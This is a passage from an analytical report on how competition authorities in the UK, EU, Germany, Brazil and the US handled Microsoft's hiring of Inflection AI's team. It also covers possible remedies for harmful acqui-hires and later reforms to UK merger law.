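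The CMA may have had better evidence, but readers cannot check, because it blacked out most of Inflection's development plans and most of what witnesses said about its difficulties. Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025), in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, read the decision as finding that Inflection had limited ability to raise the capital it needed. But in the published text, Microsoft makes the argument about money, while the CMA refers only to "challenges" in its own conclusion. The rest of one paragraph makes clear that, according to the CMA, Microsoft's papers did not treat Inflection as a credible competitor for business customers, but the redactions leave a sentence there that seems to say the opposite.

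### What became of Inflection and Pi

Pi is still running, though Inflection capped free use in August 2024. Its chief executive, Sean White, said the cap could save a lot of computing power while affecting few people, because some users were sending messages for hours at a time, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). In October 2024, a month after the clearance, Inflection launched its product for businesses and gave developers access to its models. By March 2025 the company was putting less effort into "chasing superintelligence", as Tech Brew put it.

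Inflection has since returned to the consumer market. In July 2026 it announced Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers (Inflection AI, 2026). It also improved Pi's voice and memory and added tools for reminders and shopping. The company said that Pi runs on "custom fine-tuned models", but did not say who had trained the underlying models or how many people use Pi.

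Pi therefore stayed on the market after the deal, although ACM's talk of eliminating an entrant might suggest otherwise. As the CMA expected, Inflection has not become an obvious threat to the leading chatbots. But this is a poor test of the CMA's forecast, which was about how Inflection would have done with its original team. The company has spent the years since the deal without that team. Its position today may be modest because it was always going to struggle, or because losing almost everyone held it back.

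### What Microsoft's AI group has produced

Suleyman's division has become a substantial developer of models under the name MAI. In June 2026 Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1, claiming that users preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and that it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. No independent party had yet replicated those results, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that by July Microsoft was using MAI models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features.

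In October, Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to *微软AI负责人* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng, which relayed his remarks from Business Insider. A month later, Microsoft released seven more models, described in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). One of them, MAI Code 2, is for the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026).

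Microsoft put Inflection's founders in charge of a major division, which has produced a series of models. This counts against one explanation for acqui-hires, that large companies hire people mainly to keep them away from competitors. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) call this "talent hoarding" in *Startup Acquisitions*.

The record also makes the CMA's doubts about the team's ability to innovate seem less well founded, but it does not show that the team would have done as well at Inflection. Microsoft could give the team far more money and computing power, and has hired many other people since. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds its most advanced models. No published evidence separates the contribution of the former Inflection staff from everyone else's.

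The deal may have increased competition in one respect. Microsoft now builds models that can replace OpenAI's in its own products, and the Inflection hires may have helped it do so sooner. The CMA's method could hardly account for this possibility, because it counted Microsoft and OpenAI together. But Microsoft was developing its own large models before it hired Inflection's staff, so it might have reached the same point without them.

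## Whether merger law should cover hires like this one

Four competition authorities have treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger or its equivalent. The European Commission and Germany's Bundeskartellamt had no power to go further, but the CMA and Brazil's competition authority, CADE, examined whether the deal harmed competition and cleared it. Regulators still disagree about which deals like this one merger law should cover.

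### How other authorities handled the deal

Inflection's turnover was too low for an ordinary EU merger review, so the Commission turned to Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a smaller merger that affects trade within the EU and threatens competition on their territory. In July 2024 the Commission concluded that the deal qualified and invited member states to refer it, and seven did.

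The European Commission (2024) gave two reasons for calling the deal a "concentration", the EU term for a merger. It said that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced it was moving to a different activity. The second reason makes the Commission's argument narrower than the CMA's, which depended mainly on the team. The Commission's argument would be harder to apply to a start-up that lost its staff but kept competing in the same market.

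The EU's Court of Justice ended the attempt to have the Commission review the Microsoft deal on 3 September 2024. In a case about the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, by Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, the court held that a member state cannot refer a merger to the Commission if the state has no power to review it under its own law. It also said that the Commission may not encourage states to make such requests, as Foo reported for Reuters in *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*. All seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September, a day before its deadline, that it would take no decision. Its view that the Microsoft deal was a concentration therefore has no legal force, and no court has tested it.

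The Bundeskartellamt then took up the case and called the deal a "de facto takeover", but could not review it because Pi had too few German users and Inflection fell short of the turnover thresholds. According to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), the authority presumably counted the whole company's turnover because it thought Microsoft had acquired all of Inflection's competitive potential.

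Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened its case in August 2024, after the CMA had published information about its own, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defence investigation into Microsoft/Inflection transaction*. The deal fell below Brazil's turnover threshold for mandatory notification, but CADE can call in such deals. Its tribunal voted unanimously on 13 May 2026 to do so and gave the companies 30 days to notify, according to CADE's *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026). *Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review* (Baumert, 2026) reports that Microsoft notified the deal in June.

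Brazil's competition authority, CADE, cleared the deal without restrictions in July, about 28 months after Microsoft announced it. Baumert's *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification* (2026) reports that CADE thought harm to competition unlikely but described the arrangement as a new way of acquiring assets. CADE's view on harm gives the CMA's clearance some support, although CADE was assessing effects in Brazil and had two more years of evidence.

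By June 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to gain control of Inflection without a merger review. If Microsoft should have reported the deal, the FTC could seek a fine or suspend the deal during a full investigation, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. Microsoft said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

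The FTC's Inflection inquiry was still open in March 2025, and the agency does not appear to have announced a result since. In January 2026, 19 months after the inquiry was reported, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). The FTC had therefore probably not yet settled on a general position.

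### Judging a deal by its economic substance

The CMA and Andreas Mundt of the Bundeskartellamt both think an authority should look at what the buyer gained, whatever the contracts say. José Levi, the commissioner who led the Brazilian case, applied the argument to AI start-ups, whose main assets are often intellectual property and skilled staff. According to CADE's summary of his opinion, a deal that transfers both has the economic logic of a conventional acquisition. If merger law covered only purchases of companies, a buyer could avoid review by licensing the technology and hiring the people.

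A similar case had already arisen in Germany. In 2017 the Bundeskartellamt blocked a merger between the ticket seller Eventim and Four Artists, a booking agency. Two years later the agency's managing director and 27 of its 45 employees moved to a new Eventim subsidiary, according to Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024). Becker and colleagues add that artists represented by those agents became Eventim's customers. Mundt, the authority's president, called the move "annoying" but said his office could not review it. Eventim thus gained much of what the authority had refused to let it buy, which is a strong argument against a rule based on legal form.

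Under this approach, an authority also doesn't have to prove that the companies meant to avoid a review. The CMA had to decide what Microsoft had acquired, not why it chose to hire and license. Motive matters more in the American debate, where three senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department that such deals appear to be "a tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny". Companies can usually offer another explanation, as Microsoft did when it said it had no use for the rest of Inflection.

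### The legal-certainty objection

Ronan Scanlan of the law firm Steptoe told Global Competition Review, a trade publication, that the CMA's decision could lead to "a vast number of companies having to self-assess" their hiring. A test based on economic substance is hard to apply in advance. An employer that makes offers to ten people on a rival's team does not know how many will accept, and that number may determine whether it has acquired an enterprise. The CMA can investigate after the staff have started work. Some employers might therefore make fewer offers, which would hurt the workers and weaken competition for their skills.

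Other lawyers have complained about the same uncertainty across UK merger law. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* argues that the CMA has stretched its tests to reach deals with little connection to the UK. Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) says it is often hard to rule out the CMA's power to review a deal.

Scanlan's "vast number" still seems too high. Ordinary recruitment does not transfer a distinct business activity, and most employers are too small to meet the UK thresholds even if they hire a whole team. The objection is stronger for large technology companies, which recruit constantly and already have high shares of some markets. They can afford legal advice, but it is of limited use when the CMA can choose how to describe the market and measure the shares.

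Scanlan also suggested a "quick look", in which the CMA would test the companies' claims with customers and other businesses without opening a full phase 1 investigation. This might work for a simple case, but for Inflection the most useful evidence on competition was in the companies' internal documents, and a quick look would have needed more cooperation than the companies gave the CMA.

### Deals that fall below the thresholds

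The Dutch authority, ACM, worries instead that most such deals escape review. Start-ups can be very valuable while their turnover is low, so a large company may take one over without having to notify anyone. ACM wants a "call-in power", which would let it select small deals that look harmful without requiring companies to notify all of them. With this power, it could also refer such deals to the Commission again, because under the Illumina ruling a state can refer a merger that it can review itself. Italy and Sweden already have call-in powers.

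Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, is sceptical of powers to call in deals below the usual merger thresholds, because companies cannot predict when an authority will use them. He prefers Germany's threshold based on the value of the deal, which had brought in around 130 cases by late 2024, according to the law firm Noerr. He proposed lowering the threshold from €400 million to €300 million and counting a company's likely future business in Germany as well as its current business.

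Only the second change could have affected the Inflection case, since Microsoft had already paid more than €400 million. But any forecast of how many Germans will use a new chatbot would be uncertain, so Mundt's proposal would bring back some of the unpredictability he dislikes. A call-in power suits deals like this better, provided the authority has to use it within a short, fixed period. Otherwise, companies may have to notify a deal long after completing it, as Microsoft did in Brazil more than two years later.

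### What an authority could do about a harmful hire

If the CMA finds that an ordinary merger would harm competition, it can block the purchase or make the buyer sell the business. If it had found the same about the hiring of Inflection's team, blocking the hire would have meant stopping people from taking jobs they wanted. Once people have moved, an authority can make the new employer let them go, but it cannot make them work for their old company or for a rival. Becker and colleagues argue that a ban could seriously interfere with the freedom to choose a job, especially where few other employers need the same skills. They look for remedies that would protect competition with less harm to the workers.

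One possible remedy is to spin off the unit the staff have joined. A buyer that knew in advance it would have to do this would have no reason to hire them, and employees might leave a unit sold to someone else. Another is to limit the length of their contracts, but Becker and colleagues expect only a modest effect, because the old employer may have given up its research by the time the staff are free to return. The buyer could also make a concession in another market, such as opening important infrastructure to competitors. That requires an authority to weigh a gain in one market against a loss in another, and lawyers disagree about whether EU and German law allow it.

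Becker and colleagues also propose that the buyer lend some of the staff to a competitor for a market-rate fee. In the Inflection case, Microsoft might have done this for up to three years, or until the competitor had become a viable rival. This remedy addresses the loss of a competitor most directly, because it returns skills to a competitor. The idea is plausible, since Microsoft did lend engineers to Inflection under the transition agreement.

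But providing technical support for a limited period is much easier than helping a rival build a competing product for years. The engineers would learn both companies' plans, and Microsoft would have an incentive to lend the people it needed least. The engineers would also have to agree to go, so the remedy would still interfere to some extent with their choice of employer.

Under a licensing duty, the buyer could keep the staff but would have to let other companies license the technology they go on to develop, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Becker and colleagues consider this much easier to carry out, but accept that it makes sense only if other developers can use the technology. They do not discuss the drawback that Microsoft would have less reason to invest in models its rivals could license. Someone would also have to set a price for technology that did not exist when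 the authority imposed the duty.

The mildest proposal is to make the buyer waive non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor after they leave. This would give workers more freedom and could be combined with a licensing duty. A waiver would have done little in this case, because California, where Inflection was based, already refuses to enforce most such clauses. Workers who are free to leave may also choose to stay, particularly if the new employer pays well.

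Licensing looks like the most practical remedy when rivals mainly need the technology. Lending staff is worth considering only when the team itself is irreplaceable. Both remedies would need supervision for years. German merger law rules out conditions that require ongoing control of a company's behaviour, although Becker and colleagues argue for a flexible reading in cases like this. The CMA has recently become more willing to consider behavioural remedies, but it still prefers structural ones such as a sale.

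### Later deals of the same kind

In June 2024, Amazon hired the founders and many of the staff of Adept, a start-up developing AI agents, and licensed its technology. Reuters reported the following month that the FTC had asked Amazon about the deal, but no authority is known to have made a decision on it.

Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024. CADE dismissed its case on that deal in the same session that it ordered Microsoft to notify the Inflection deal. The commissioner in charge, Camila Alves, accepted that such deals can affect competition even when nobody buys the company, but she decided against a review after considering how useful it would be, legal certainty and the time that had passed, among other factors. CADE did not explain in its public summary why these factors counted against reviewing Google's deal but not Microsoft's, which was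 several months older. This difference supports the complaint that companies cannot easily predict how an authority will use a call-in power.

CADE stressed that the dismissal did not amount to approval of future deals. It also opened investigations into Google's deals with Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, and Hume AI, which develops voice models. It has not announced a result in either.

The largest test may be a deal by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In December 2025 it took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. The US Justice Department opened an inquiry soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a New York Times report. The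 department could seek fines but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

Stanciuc thinks wrongdoing may be hard to prove because Groq still exists and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. Inflection also survived and granted only a non-exclusive licence, but the CMA still found a merger. Under the CMA's reasoning, the Groq case would depend mainly on how many of its staff moved to Nvidia and whether they continued the same work there.

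As far as is known, the CMA has not opened a formal review of any of these later deals, and no authority has blocked one or imposed conditions. So far, the Inflection decision has influenced what regulators say they can review more than what companies are allowed to do.

### Changes in UK law and practice

The UK's new thresholds, in force since January 2025, on balance make it easier to review a hire by a very large company. Microsoft very probably meets the new 33% test with products such as desktop operating systems. The business it hires from needs only a connection to the UK and does not have to supply the same goods or services. In a case like Inflection, the CMA would therefore no longer need to count ChatGPT as part of Microsoft. The £10 million turnover condition added to the older share of supply test protects most small employers.

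The government has since proposed to make the CMA's powers more predictable. It consulted from 20 January to 31 March 2026 on the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* (2026), and on 13 May it announced a Competition Reform Bill. The Bill would narrow the measures for shares of supply and limit the factors the CMA can use to find material influence.

Lawyers expect little change in practice. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under competition reform* notes that the factors left on the list would still give the CMA considerable flexibility. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* says the CMA would also keep full discretion over which goods or services it looks at. Cleary Gottlieb thinks the proposals do not go far enough, while the CMA replied that broader changes were unnecessary and could themselves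 create uncertainty. None of the proposed limits concerns the meaning of "enterprise", so the CMA could still treat a team as a business.

The CMA's approach has changed more than its powers. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair and pressed the agency to do more for growth, and the CMA responded by promising faster and more predictable reviews. By early 2026 its interventions had fallen sharply, according to Paul Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*. The CMA could review a similar hire today at least as easily, but it might be less inclined to.

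Microsoft may also face a separate duty to report some deals in advance if the CMA gives it "strategic market status" in business software. This designation is for companies with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA proposed it on 16 October 2026. On 2 December it published the consultation responses in an update to its *Proposed decision* (2026), but did not designate Microsoft. It has until 13 February 2027 to decide.

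Even if the CMA goes ahead, the reporting duty would not cover a deal like Inflection's. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a designated company must report a deal worth at least £25 million if the deal raises its shareholding or voting rights in a business connected to the UK past 15%, 25% or 50%. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying any shares, so it would have had nothing to report, and the CMA would again have to find a similar deal for itself.
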